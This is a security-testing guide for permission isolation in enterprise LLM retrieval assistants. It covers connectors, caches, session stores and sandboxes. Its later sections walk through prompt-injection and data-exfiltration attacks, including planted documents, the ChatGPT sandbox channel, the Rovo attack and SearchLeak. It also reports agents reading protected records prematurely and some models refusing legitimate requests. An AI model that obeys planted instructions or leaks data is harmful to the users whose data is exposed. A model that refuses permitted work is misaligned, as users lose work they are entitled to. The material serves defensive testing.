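A synced connector can read almost everything, but it serves users who are allowed to read very little. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates the danger with an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. A compiler there had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

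*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) turns this into a condition. If *R* is the set of permitted pairs of reader and resource, an agent that opens a resource for a user is a confused deputy when

$$(\text{user}, \text{resource}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (\text{agent}, \text{resource}) \in R$$

The connector's service account must be able to read the Alder contract so that Ana can find it, even though Ben is not allowed to read it. This difference in access becomes a fault only when the assistant uses the service account's rights to answer Ben.

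*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested whether a model can itself check that a user has permission, using agents that had wider access than the people they served. Each of 100 tasks came in two versions with the same request but different facts in the company's records, so that the request was authorised in only one of them. To pass a pair, an agent had to do the work in the authorised version and cause no harm in the other. The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8 per cent of the pairs.

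Most violations (78.3 per cent) were premature reads, in which the agent opened a protected record before checking whether it was allowed to. Even if the agent then refused the request, it had already read the record. The two GPT-6.2 configurations rarely made premature reads, but they refused between 31.8 and 45.2 per cent of legitimate requests.

Zhao and Lin chose some tasks because they were hard for models, so these figures probably overstate how often models fail in everyday use. In a separate set of 12 tasks, telling four models which checks to make raised their success rates to between 97 and 100 per cent. This large improvement doesn't justify relying on the model to enforce the contract, because someone has to foresee every check and put it in the instructions. Zhao and Lin likewise treat the model's judgement as a supplement to technical enforcement, not a replacement for it.

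### Six checks on the connector

The AI red team at NVIDIA, the chip company, lists insecure permissions on RAG data among its three most significant findings. It commonly sees three causes:

- People haven't set or maintained the permissions correctly in the source.
- The index doesn't reproduce the source's permissions, often because the connector reads with a token that has too much access.
- Permission changes take too long to reach the index.

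NVIDIA gives no figures for how often each fault occurs, so the list only helps a tester decide where to look. The team also commonly finds that too many people can write to the data. For instance, if an assistant searches Ana's email, anyone who knows her address can add text to the assistant's index by emailing her.

Six checks cover the way a connector reads and copies permissions:

| Check | What the tester does | Correct result |
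| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Tries to read a site outside the project with the service account | The source refuses |
| Import | Compares the stored permissions of the contract and the price list | They differ, and both match the drive |
| Translation | Shares marker documents in every way the drive allows | The same people can read each one in both places |
| Identity | Searches as users whose names differ between systems | Each user gets only their own access |
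| Unreadable permissions | Stops the connector from reading one document's ACL | Nobody can retrieve the document, and staff get an alert |
| Borrowed connection | Connects a source as Ana and asks about it as Ben | Ben gets nothing through Ana's connection |

The service account only needs to read the indexed folders and their permissions, but it often gets much more access. For SharePoint, both AWS's *Document-level access controls* and Microsoft's guide to its SharePoint indexer specify either Sites.FullControl.All, which covers every site and allows far more than reading, or Sites.Selected, which an administrator grants site by site. By contrast, the ten permissions Microsoft lists for its connector to Confluence, Atlassian's wiki software, are all read-only.

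To check the scope of the connector's permissions, the tester puts a marker document on a site that the assistant has no reason to index, then requests it with the service account's credentials. If the request succeeds, anyone who steals the credentials can see the document, even if the assistant's users can't. The tester should therefore check how the owner protects the credentials. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for building AI applications, the SharePoint connector logs in with a certificate file. If the administrator sets no password for the file, the service tries the application's ID as the password. AWS recommends always setting a strong password.

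Sometimes a connector imports content without its permissions. In the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, each connection is set to either "only people with access to this data source" or "visible to everyone". According to Microsoft, an administrator who picked the wrong setting has to delete the connection and create it again. In Bedrock, the choice is permanent for each source. A Bedrock knowledge base, which is a searchable collection, can combine several sources. *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, on the software blog Barking Iguana, points out that a source with permissions switched off still returns everything to everyone. The tester therefore has to check each source separately.

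A custom connector needs more attention because Microsoft's *Understand access controls and data security* leaves it to the developer to read the source's permissions and build an ACL for each item. Every ACL must have at least one entry, but an entry that grants access to "everyone" meets that requirement. A developer in a hurry could use that entry for every item, and searches would still work.

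To find such mistakes in Microsoft 365, an administrator can enter a document's ID in the index browser, see which groups may read it and look up a named user. If the user does not appear there, Microsoft suggests that one possible reason is a failed identity match.

### Nested groups, guests, links and inherited restrictions

People can share a file in ways that have no exact equivalent in the index. The tester makes a marker document for each one:

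| Marker document on Alder's drive | Who should find it | What the vendors document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open to a group that contains the legal group | Ana | Bedrock resolves nested groups from SharePoint |
| Shared with an outside guest | The guest and the file's other readers | Azure AI Search's SharePoint indexer doesn't support guests |
| Shared with all Alder staff by link | All Alder staff | The Azure indexer doesn't support such links |
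| Open to all staff, with a rule that denies Ben | Ana | In Bedrock, a denial overrides any permission |
| In a folder for the legal group, with no permissions of its own | Ana | The Azure indexer works out each file's effective permissions |

Most of the gaps block legitimate access rather than leak data. If the index ignores a sharing link, some staff can't find a file they are allowed to read. Ignoring a denial or an inherited restriction is much worse, because the index then shows a file to someone the source excludes. The tests for denials and inherited restrictions should come first.

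Microsoft's Confluence connector recognised restrictions set directly on a page but not those inherited from a parent page. Atlassian's *Copilot Connector Exposes Content from Pages with Inherited (Not Explicit) Restrictions* gives steps to reproduce the fault. An administrator creates a wiki space open to all users, restricts one page to a group and adds child pages, which inherit the restriction in Confluence. A user outside the group could still ask Copilot about the child pages and get their contents.

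In *Anyone has experience with Confluence Copilot connector?*, an administrator named G.A. (2025) described encountering the problem during a trial, when users saw content in Copilot that they couldn't open in Confluence. G.A. at first reasonably suspected the administrator's account that had authorised the connection, because it could read everything. Microsoft's engineers instead traced the leak to the Confluence interface, which didn't return inherited restrictions. They had chosen not to reconstruct these restrictions, partly to avoid guessing at another company's rules and partly because doing so would slow down the copying of large wikis.

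Each company could therefore say that its own software worked as designed. Only a test that included a child page and covered the whole path from the wiki to the answer would have caught the leak.

Microsoft's *Admins can manage access more precisely with support for nested permissions* (2025), a product roadmap entry, now lists support for such hierarchies as launched, with general release planned for April 2026. An owner who connected a wiki before then should still repeat Atlassian's steps, because the update doesn't prove that the permissions already in the index are right.

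A connector can also give more people access to a space than the wiki does. Microsoft explains that if a space is open to all Confluence users, the connector makes it available to everyone in the organisation. Suppose only 12 people at Alder, all lawyers, have wiki accounts. If they left a space open to "all users", meaning one another, the connector would open it to the sales team. To test this, the tester puts a marker in an open space and searches for it as Ben, who has no wiki account.

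Tests should also cover very long permission lists. Azure AI Search supports up to 1,000 permission entries per SharePoint file, and Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)* warns that the service may not enforce permissions beyond that limit. A script can create a file with 1,001 entries, then check access for the last reader listed and for someone who isn't on the list.

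### Matching people and handling failures

Ana may be registered under different identifiers in the drive and the assistant. Bedrock matches people by exact email address. If Ana is "ana@alder.example" in one system and "a.silva@alder.example" in the other, she gets no results and no error, according to AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement*.

A loose match is more dangerous. When Confluence addresses differ from Microsoft login names, an administrator can give the connector a rule that converts one into the other. A careless rule might keep only the part before the @ sign, which would match the outside contractor "ana@contractor.example" to Ana. The tester creates two accounts whose addresses differ only in the part the rule discards, gives one access to a marker document and searches as the other.

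If Ana leaves and Alder gives her address to a new employee, an index that matches by address may give that employee Ana's documents. AWS makes the application's owner responsible for catching this, with the live recheck as a backup where the connector supports it.

Groups can also be matched incorrectly. Some sources have groups that don't exist in the company's directory, such as Confluence's local groups, and Microsoft's *Use external groups to manage permissions to Copilot connectors data sources* recommends recreating them as separate "external groups". A developer who matches groups by name instead could confuse a wiki group called "legal", which includes contractors, with the directory's legal team. A tester can check for this using two groups with the same name but different members.

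The connector will sometimes fail to read a document's permissions. To simulate this, the tester removes the connector's right to read one marker document's ACL but lets it keep reading the text, if the source allows that. Nobody should then be able to find the document. Microsoft's Confluence connector follows this rule for content with no permission information, and the index browser marks an item that nobody can read as "deny all".

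The same caution can make a broken connector look secure. In Bedrock, if an administrator forgets to approve one SharePoint permission, the live check fails for every document, and the service silently omits them all. A tester would discover the mistake only because Ana's positive control fails.

In the last of the six checks, Ana connects a source with her own login, and Ben asks about a document that only she can read. Ben should get nothing, or a request to connect his own account. The tester then has Ana build a shared assistant that uses her connection, and repeats the question from Ben's account. If the assistant uses Ana's token to answer, Ben can read Ana's files, which is a confused deputy problem. Products may offer this sharing on purpose, in which case Ana needs a clear warning before she shares the assistant.

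### Measuring how long access lasts after revocation

The exposure window is the time between the moment when the source stops allowing a read and the moment when the assistant stops returning the text. With a synced connector, its greatest length is roughly

$$W_{\max} = T_{\text{sync}} + T_{\text{processing}} + T_{\text{cache}}$$

Here *T*<sub>sync</sub> is the time between two readings of the permissions, *T*<sub>processing</sub> is the time the connector takes to update the index, and *T*<sub>cache</sub> is how long the application may reuse an old result. If the connector reads permissions every 24 hours and takes two hours to update the index, and the application reuses results for up to one hour, Ana could keep her access for up to 27 hours. If permissions change at random times, the typical figure is nearer 15 hours, because the next reading is on average 12 hours away.

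A single measurement can therefore be misleading. A tester who revokes access just before a sync will record a short window and may report that the system is fast. The following procedure aims for the longest one:

1. Put Ana and a second test user in the legal group, and confirm that both can retrieve a marker from the Alder contract.
2. Wait for a sync to finish, then remove Ana from the group.
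3. Try to open the contract on the drive as Ana, and record when the drive first refuses.
4. Search for the marker as Ana every five minutes and keep each retrieval trace.
5. Record the last search that returns the marker and the first that doesn't, and continue for a while in case it comes back.
6. Confirm that the second user can still retrieve the marker.

The third step separates the drive's delay from the assistant's. The sixth shows that Ana lost the document because of her permissions, not because the index was down. Searching every five minutes can distort the result, since some caches restart their timer whenever someone uses an entry. The tester can check for this by removing another account's access at the same time and searching from it only once, shortly after Ana's access ends.

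The tester should then put Ana back in the legal group and remove the group's access to the contract's folder. Ana loses access in both cases, but the change may reach the assistant by different routes. Azure AI Search looks up a user's groups at the time of the search, so Ana's removal from a directory group takes effect without a sync, apart from any caching. But it copies the folder's permissions in advance and doesn't automatically detect a change that files inherit from a folder. According to Microsoft, the index keeps the old permissions until someone requests a resync. The exposure window for that change therefore has no upper limit, and a tester who only removed Ana from the group would miss it.

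**A deleted document.** The tester repeats the procedure but deletes the contract, and in another run deletes only the paragraph with the marker. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) timed both cases for Microsoft 365 Copilot with files in SharePoint. Copilot went on using a deleted document for 42 seconds in one experiment and 164 in another. When only the information was deleted and the document was kept, Copilot went on using the information for longer, 74 and 183 seconds.

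Those were Microsoft's own files, and outside sources can take much longer. By default, the Confluence connector looks for new and edited pages every 15 minutes. But according to Microsoft's deployment guide, as it stood in mid-2026, only a full crawl, once every 24 hours, picked up deletions and permission changes, so a deleted page could remain for up to a day. In its comparison with competitors, Microsoft criticises their synced connectors for a "stale permissions window", which its own connector also had.

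Microsoft's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025), a roadmap entry updated in October 2026, now lists more frequent permission syncs as launched. The entry covers permissions, not deletions, so a tester should separately measure how long deletions take to sync.

**A disabled account.** Alder might also disable Ana's account. New logins should then fail immediately, but a session that is already open may keep working. To test this, the tester opens a session as Ana, disables the account and keeps asking questions. With a synced connector, the copied ACL may still list Ana, so blocking her depends largely on whether the application checks that her account is still active. With delegated access, the tester also checks whether the drive still accepts the token it issued to the assistant, including for any weekly summary Ana had scheduled.

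The acceptable delay between revoking a person's access and the change taking effect in the LLM application depends on the documents. A day may be fine for a price list but far too long for a merger file, especially as people often lose access because they are leaving the organization. The owner should set a limit before the test so that the tester can compare the result with it.

### How three platforms handle permissions

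The vendors' documentation gives the tester a set of promises to check:

| | Amazon Bedrock managed knowledge bases | Azure AI Search with SharePoint (preview) | Microsoft 365 Copilot with Confluence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying of ACLs | If the owner turns it on when creating the source | If the owner configures it | On by default |
| Group membership | From the last sync | Looked up during the search | From the last sync |
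| Live recheck of each document | For SharePoint, Google Drive and several others, but not for Amazon S3 storage or custom sources | No, but a separate live option searches SharePoint directly | No, it uses the copied ACL |
| If the permission check fails | Leaves out the affected documents | Returns an error for the whole search | Shows content without permission information to nobody |

All three fail closed, meaning they withhold documents when something goes wrong. Azure's failures are the easiest to notice because a search that can't check permissions returns an error and no results. Bedrock can return the remaining documents, which keeps the assistant working but may leave Ana with an incomplete answer.

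Bedrock rechecks permissions live, which gives it the shortest documented delay, typically about two minutes after SharePoint records the change. It uses the service account to check whether Ana still has access, so Ana doesn't have to sign in to SharePoint separately. Amazon S3 and custom sources have no live permission system to check, so access depends on the permission file the owner last supplied.

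This design still depends on the application to send the correct user's email address. AWS describes the feature as filtering and "not a security boundary", because Bedrock accepts whatever address the application gives it. If Ben can change that address to Ana's, the recheck will correctly confirm that Ana may read the contract, and Ben will receive it.

Azure AI Search takes the user's login token instead, which is harder to forge, but the application has to send it. Two preview versions from 2025 returned every document if the application used a service key and left the token out. Microsoft changed this in November 2025, and a search without a user token now returns only public documents. Given the old behaviour, testers have good reason to include a request without a user token in every test rather than rely on the current documentation. Authorised administrators can also add an instruction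 to a search that turns off permission filtering for troubleshooting, so the tester should confirm that the application's own account doesn't have that right.

### When the source shares too much

The assistant will reveal some confidential information even if the connector passes every check. Suppose someone in Alder's legal team saves a draft redundancy plan in a folder open to all staff. The connector copies the folder's permissions correctly and the filter applies them. When Ben asks what is planned for the sales team next year, the assistant quotes the draft.

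Retrieval isolation has held, because the drive allows Ben to read the file. He could have opened it on any day that year, but only if he knew that it existed and where to look. Now he can get its contents by asking the assistant an ordinary question. The assistant's owner can fairly say that the mistake is in the folder's permissions, but the problem still belongs in the report because the assistant has made a harmless-looking mistake much easier to exploit.

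An authorisation matrix built from the drive's permissions can't reveal this, because it records Ben's access as correct. The tester needs another source for what the permissions should be. For example, the tester can ask the heads of the legal and personnel departments which kinds of document should never be open to all staff, then search for those topics from a newly registered account with no groups. Any document the search returns is open to everyone.

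Searching a live index for wrongly shared documents could show the tester real salaries or details of legal disputes. It is safer to list the documents whose stored permissions include all staff, sort them by folder and give the list to the folders' owners. They can often recognise a mistake from the path alone, and the tester never has to read the text.

The fix is to correct the folder's permissions and then repeat the revocation test, because the index may keep the old permissions for some time. If there are thousands of such folders, the owner can limit what the service account may read in the meantime. G.A. did this after the Confluence leak, giving the account access only to pages the company considered open internally. The assistant then can't expose the contents of a restricted folder because of a permission mistake, but Ana also can't use it to search her own contracts.

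Microsoft offers a milder measure called Restricted Content Discovery, which keeps a site's files out of Copilot's search results for people who haven't recently used them. It doesn't change the permissions, so Ben can still open the redundancy plan if someone sends him the address.

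## Testing other routes across the boundary: caches, sessions, logs and planted documents

The tests so far cover the Alder contract's path from the shared drive through the index to Ana's prompt. Once Ana has asked about the notice period, the application may have cached the answer, saved the conversation and written the whole prompt to a log, leaving copies of the clause outside the index. If Ben can read any of those copies, even a perfect search filter won't stop him.

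Each route needs its own check:

| Route | What the tester does | Correct result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer cache | Asks a question as Ana, then the same question as Ben | Ben doesn't get Ana's answer |
| Conversation memory | Requests Ana's conversation as Ben, by its identifier | The server refuses |
| File preview | Opens the contract's preview as Ben, and again with no login | The server refuses both |
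| Logs and traces | Searches them for a marker that Ana retrieved, and lists who can read each copy | Only staff whom the owner has approved |
| Index credentials | Tries Alder's credentials on Birch's index, and from outside the network | Both attempts fail |
| Stored embeddings | Looks for exports, backups and responses that contain them | Only accounts that may read the text can read its embeddings |
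| Execution environment | Writes a marker from Ben's session and looks for it from Chloe's | Chloe's session finds nothing |

### Caches that ignore who is asking

Calling a model is slow and costs money, so developers often store answers for reuse. A semantic cache compares each new question with earlier ones by meaning, and returns a stored answer if it finds a close enough match. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* reports that such caches reuse answers across users, and that Azure, AWS and Alibaba have built them into their services.

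Ana's and Ben's questions about the notice period have the same embedding, so a cache that compares only embeddings will return Ana's answer to Ben. According to tianpan.co (2026), a software engineering blog, ordinary users with similar questions are a bigger risk than attackers. The usual monitoring also won't reveal the leak, according to the blog. Operators watch how often the cache has an answer and how fast it responds, and a leaked answer improves both figures.

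The cache test starts with Ana asking her question twice, and the tester confirms from the logs that her second answer came from the cache. Ben then asks the same question, first in the same words and then in different words. The tester empties the cache and repeats the test with Ben first. If the application stores his "no information found" and gives it to Ana, nothing has leaked, but the cache is still returning answers without checking who is asking.

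The simplest fix is to include the company and the user's groups in the cache key, the value that the application looks up. A separate cache for each user is safer but will save much less money. Another option is to store a list of the source chunks with each answer and check that the next reader is allowed to open all of them. This also handles the case where Ana loses access after the application has cached her answer.

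A key can include the right information and still fail. Spring's *Semantic Cache Cross-Tenant Isolation Bypass via SHA-256 Truncation* (2026), an advisory from August, covers version 2.0.0 of Spring AI. The framework used a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the context, to separate answers given under different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions). Unrelated contexts could end up sharing answers. As the title indicates, the framework had shortened the hash. If a hash has *b* bits and there are *n* different contexts, the chance that at least two share a hash is about

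$$1 - e^{-n^2/2^{\,b+1}}$$

With an assumed 32 bits, the chance of a collision is 1.2 per cent for 10,000 contexts and 69 per cent for 100,000. With the full 256 bits, it is practically zero. A test with three users would almost certainly miss such a collision, so the tester should check the framework's version and read the code that builds the key. A hash of the system prompt also can't separate Alder from Birch if both companies use the same prompt.

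Attackers can also use a shared cache to give another user a false answer. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) describes a method that searches for an ending to add to the attacker's question so that its key matches the victim's. The victim then receives the answer stored for the attacker. In an agent, that answer may also affect which tool the model calls next. Including the company in the key keeps Chloe from doing this to Ana, but Ben might still be able to if Alder's staff share a cache.

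An embedding cache, which stores embeddings so that the application doesn't have to calculate them again, needs less attention. The same text gives the same embedding whoever sends it, so Ben could calculate any embedding he gets from a shared cache himself. A faster response may still reveal that somebody has already sent the same text. The application mustn't store search results under the same key, because they depend on the user.

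A prefix cache in the model server keeps the intermediate calculations for the start of a prompt and reuses them for any prompt that starts the same way. NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* explains that an attacker can use the resulting difference in response times to infer other users' questions or text that the application added. Ben could recover Alder's clause this way only by guessing the text and getting it into the same position in the prompt, so this is a low priority for most owners. NVIDIA recommends placing a unique session identifier early in the prompt so that nothing after it can match another session's prompt. An identifier for each company would allow more reuse, but colleagues could still probe one another's prompts.

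### Conversation memory

A stored conversation includes the text that the assistant retrieved for it, often without the permission fields. AI Engineering Explorer's *Cross-Tenant / Cross-Session Data Leakage*, an unsigned reference page, describes a session store that keeps every user's conversations under one set of keys. If Alder and Birch each have a conversation numbered 1042, one company can get the other's history. The page cites no incident, but the check takes little effort. If the application allows it, the tester creates conversations with the same identifier in two test tenants, then opens each from the other account.

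The page also warns about background programs that serve several tenants and keep one user's details in memory when the next request arrives. A tester who tests the accounts one at a time won't trigger this leak. A script should send requests as Ana, Ben and Chloe simultaneously, with a different marker in each conversation, and search every response for the other two users' markers.

Permissions can also change during a conversation. Ana retrieves the notice clause on Monday and leaves the legal team on Tuesday. On Wednesday she reopens the chat and asks the assistant to summarise the clause. A new search would correctly return nothing, but the assistant can answer from the chat history. The owner may accept this, since Ana has already read the clause. The access is harder to defend if the assistant has saved the clause as a long-term memory and uses it in new conversations.

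### Four flaws in Dify

Dify is an open-source platform on which companies build LLM applications, either on their own servers or on a shared cloud service. In June 2026 Shani and Zaban (2026), in *DifyTap*, reported four flaws in it:

| Flaw | What an attacker could reach | Boundary crossed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracing settings | Every new message and answer in another customer's application | Between tenants |
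| Plugin service | Internal functions, in practice mostly performance data | Between tenants, in principle |
| Document preview | The first 3,000 characters of any uploaded document | Between tenants |
| File attachment | The contents of another user's file | Between users of one tenant |

Tracing sends a copy of an application's prompts and answers to a monitoring service for developers to study. Dify didn't check whether the person changing the tracing settings belonged to the company that owned the application. An attacker could therefore have every later conversation sent to their own monitoring account. The attacker needed the application's internal identifier, which Dify gave to anyone who opened the application.

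According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-41947* (2026), an attacker needed an account with the editor role to exploit the tracing flaw, although Shani and Zaban count two of the four flaws as requiring no login. This was hardly an obstacle on Dify's cloud service, where anyone could register for free. To attack a company's own server, the attacker would have needed an account on that server.

The plugin flaw has the highest severity score of the four, 9.4 out of 10, although it exposed the least. Dify's public server was supposed to check the tenant before passing a request to an internal service. But it built the internal address partly from text the user supplied, so a user could redirect the request. Most of the internal functions didn't work with redirected requests. Shani and Zaban still call the flaw fundamental, because any function that Dify added later might have been reachable.

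Both file flaws came from incomplete permission checks. Normally, a user who couldn't see a conversation couldn't get a link to its files. The preview function skipped this check and required only a file's identifier. The attachment function checked that the file belonged to the user's company, but not to the user. In the contract assistant, that check would stop Chloe, but Ben could still attach Ana's file to his own message and ask the model to repeat it.

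The identifiers were long and random, so an attacker had to obtain one first. A tester can copy one from Ana's session, but the report should then say how Ben could realistically have obtained it, because that affects the severity. The tester should also open one of Ana's temporary file links as Ben. Dify's links expired after five minutes by default, but until then anyone could use them any number of times.

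Dify fixed all four flaws in version 1.15.0. None of them involved a search, so all of Ben's and Chloe's forbidden searches could have correctly returned nothing while these routes were open.

### Logs, index credentials and deleted sessions

To test the logs, the tester has Ana retrieve a marker and then looks for it everywhere the system records requests, such as application logs, traces, error reports and the model provider's console. Support staff or contractors who can open those records may have no right to read the contract. Access to a log should therefore be as strict as access to the most sensitive document whose text it contains, or the application should record chunk identifiers instead of text.

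To test for leaked credentials, the tester searches the logs, the configuration files and the code sent to the browser for passwords and keys to the index. Finding none doesn't rule out a later leak, so the owner should also give the tester one. The tester then counts what it opens and checks whether it works from an ordinary laptop outside the company's network, and whether it stops working once the owner replaces it.

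In *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested several of these routes on a system they had designed. The system treats a company's departments as separate tenants and gives each its own copy of the model and its own vector database. "Burn-after-use" means the system deletes the conversation, uploaded files and temporary embeddings when a session ends.

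They first had users in three departments (personnel, finance, and research and development) ask for one another's secrets. For each ordered pair of departments, they calculated the share of questions that produced a leak, and then averaged the pairs:

$$\text{CTLR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(t',t)\in\mathcal{P}} \text{CTLR}_{t'\to t}$$

Here *t′* is the attacker's department, *t* is the victim's, and 𝒫 is the set of pairs, six in this case. An average can hide a serious fault in one pair. If finance could obtain personnel records with 30 per cent of its questions and the other five pairs were secure, the overall rate would be only 5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues report that no question succeeded, but the 127 test runs they count don't include these questions.

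Those 127 runs covered infrastructure and deletion:

| Test | Failures | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessed or leaked database credentials | 2 of 35 attempts | 6% |
| Leaked data in the shared logs that a tenant could see | 2 of 20 entries | 10% |
| Files left on the user's computer after a crash | 3 of 30 runs | 10% |
| Data left on the server after a failed deletion | 4 of 30 runs | 13% |
| Deletion timer disrupted | 2 of 10 runs | 20% |
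| Screen capture | Assumed, not measured | 50% |

The 6 per cent figure for credentials understates the exposure, because it is a share of attempts and each of the two successes opened a whole database. If the test had the same three departments as the questions did, the attackers got into two of the three databases. The rate is also a poor guide to other companies, because it depends on how weak the passwords were and how many guesses the testers made. The design is more useful than the rate, because with separate credentials for each tenant, a leaked password exposes only one tenant.

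The overall success rate for deletion, 76.75 per cent, is the average of the last four rows, including the assumed one. In the three tests that Zhang and colleagues ran, deletion failed in 9 of 70 runs, or 13 per cent. A failed deletion is not necessarily a leak, because Ben can't read a file left on Ana's own computer unless he can get into that computer.

The application sent its deletion request to the server only once, so a lost connection left the data in place. A crash could also stop the local deletion halfway. To test for both failures, the tester puts a marker in a session, ends the session, and cuts the network or kills the program during the deletion. After a restart, the tester searches the disk and the server for the marker. A deletion job that retries until the server confirms success would fix most of these failures.

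### Recovering text from stored embeddings

Attackers can often rebuild text from its embedding, as Ammann and colleagues warned. This matters most where the embeddings and the text are stored separately, because someone who steals the whole index already has the text. But an owner might encrypt the text and leave the embeddings readable, or send embeddings to an outside analytics company on the assumption that they are meaningless numbers.

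The tester first finds out who can get the embeddings. Some search functions return them with the results, and backups and debugging exports may also contain them. If only people allowed to read the Alder contract can get its embeddings, there is nothing more to test.

A simple demonstration may do more than a specialised reconstruction program to persuade the owner that stored embeddings can reveal text. Suppose the attacker knows every word of a chunk except the number of days in a notice period. The tester writes 365 versions, one for each possible period up to a year, and converts them with the same embedding model. If the real period is 83 days, that version should match the stored embedding almost exactly, which reveals the number. This works only if the attacker knows or can guess the rest of the chunk, as with form letters and standard contracts. If the test fails, the embeddings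 may still be unsafe, because a reconstruction program doesn't need a list of candidates.

Besides restricting access, the owner should leave embeddings out of search responses and delete them along with the document.

### Shared execution environments

Many assistants can write and run code, for example to add up the figures in a price list. The provider runs this code in a container, a closed-off environment on its servers. If two users' containers can exchange data, code in one session can collect what the other session has retrieved.

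Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* reported an early case in which all the GPTs a person used (customised versions of ChatGPT, often built by strangers) ran in the same container, so one GPT could read or overwrite files that the person had given to another. OpenAI fixed this in May 2024, but the test is still a good starting point. The tester asks each session for the name of the machine it is running on, then lists the files. Two sessions on the same machine, or an unfamiliar file, are reasons to investigate further.

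Separate containers can still share a service. On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, published *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, which describes a channel between ChatGPT accounts. To keep the containers off the internet, OpenAI had them fetch software packages from an internal server. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that any container could attach notes to items on that server, and containers from other accounts could read those notes.

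An attack took four steps:

1. The attacker left a command in a note on the package server.
2. The victim entered a prompt or opened a shared conversation that contained a hidden instruction to look there.
3. During an ordinary reply, ChatGPT read the command and carried it out with the victim's own access.
4. It left the result in another note, which the attacker's session collected.

In the demonstration, the attacker received email data from the victim's connected Gmail account. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), the victim's only clue was a label beside the reply, which appeared after ChatGPT had read the data. OpenAI has shut down the package server involved.

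The attack combined a shared channel with a prompt injection, but a tester can confirm the channel without the injection. The tester runs code in one test account that writes a marker to every place it can reach, including temporary files and any shared service. Code in a second account then looks for the marker. If it finds the marker, the containers aren't isolated, even if the model would refuse every malicious instruction. The provider has to agree to this test first.

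The tester should also check whether the container can reach the internet, because an attacker with a path out doesn't need a second account. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (March 2026) describes such a path out of ChatGPT's supposedly closed environment, through which a single malicious prompt could send out messages and uploaded files.

### The two-account test for planted documents

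In the routes above, Ana's data reaches Ben. Text can also travel from Ben to Ana. If Ben saves a file that contains instructions and the assistant retrieves it for Ana, those instructions can affect her session. Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, showed that when a user asked Microsoft's Copilot about a malicious document, the attacker gained a live connection to the chat and could send further prompts and read the replies.

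A test can establish the first part of such an attack with a harmless instruction. Suppose Ben writes a page about travel expenses that tells the assistant to end its answer with an invented word spelled backwards. The reversal matters because a model may quote the page, instruction included, without obeying it. If the reply contains the reversed word, the model followed the instruction. The test then goes as follows:

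1. As Ana, ask about travel expenses 20 times without the page, and confirm that the reversed word never appears.
2. As Ben, submit the page by the route a real user would take.
3. Read the stored chunks. The instruction should be in the same chunk as the text about expenses, because otherwise a search may return one without the other.
4. Ask Ana's question again and check in the retrieval trace that the instruction reached her prompt.
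5. Only then, look for the reversed word in the answer, and repeat the question 20 times.
6. Delete the page, empty the caches and confirm that the word no longer appears.

If the tester skips the third and fourth steps, a clean answer could mean several different things:

| In the index? | In Ana's prompt? | Reversed word in the answer? | What the tester has learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | No | Ingestion rejected or lost the text; the model is untested |
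| Yes | No | No | The search ranked the page too low or filtered it out; the model is untested |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model ignored this instruction in these runs |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model obeys instructions in retrieved text |

Whether the result is a security failure also depends on who planted the page. If Ben saved it in a folder open to all Alder staff, Ana is allowed to read it, so ingestion and retrieval worked correctly. Any failure is in the model or the code that builds the prompt. If Chloe planted the page from Birch, its presence in Ana's prompt is an isolation failure, even if the model ignores the instruction. The tester would check ingestion first, in case Chloe forged the company field, and then the filter.

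A document from an outsider is the hardest case to classify, because it can reach the system without anyone exceeding their permissions. For example, a supplier emails Alder a brochure, somebody saves it to the shared drive, and the connector copies it. The owner can limit the damage by keeping outside documents in a separate collection, or by turning off tools such as email whenever the prompt contains text from those documents.

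If the model obeys the first instruction, a second test checks whether Ben's text can direct a search under Ana's permissions. The planted page contains an instruction to search for another document that Ana may read and Ben may not, and to include that document's marker in the answer. Only Ana sees the answer, so nothing leaks, and an attacker would still need a way to get the result out. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack in which planted instructions made Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, send out tickets and wiki pages without the victim clicking anything, even though the organisation had restricted its web searches.

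### SearchLeak: data that left under the victim's own permissions

In June 2026 the data security company Varonis published an attack on the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot that is difficult to classify. As Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains, the victim only had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The attack combined three flaws:

- The link could contain a question, and Copilot treated it as instructions and ran it as soon as the page opened.
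- Copilot made its answers safe only after it had finished writing them. Until then, the browser would load any image that the answer contained.
- The page accepted images only from approved sites, but these included Microsoft's search engine Bing, which would fetch an image from any address it received.

The attacker's question told Copilot to find an email and put its title into an image address. The browser passed the address to Bing, and Bing requested the image from the attacker's server, which recorded the title. Email titles sometimes contain login codes, and the same method could reach calendar entries and files. The Next Web reports that Microsoft registered the flaw on 4 June and rated it critical. Microsoft has since fixed it.

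The search satisfied the formula for retrieval isolation, because the user was the victim and Copilot retrieved only what the victim may read. There are two good objections to ending the analysis there.

One explanation is that the attacker wrote the question. A login proves whose session it is but not who wrote the question, and a policy applied to the author would have refused the request. This explanation describes the attack well, and the attack resembles the case of the compiler that overwrote the billing file for a user. But authorship would make a poor rule for the search, because the server can't tell who wrote a piece of text. The application can still ask Ana to confirm a question that arrived in a link.

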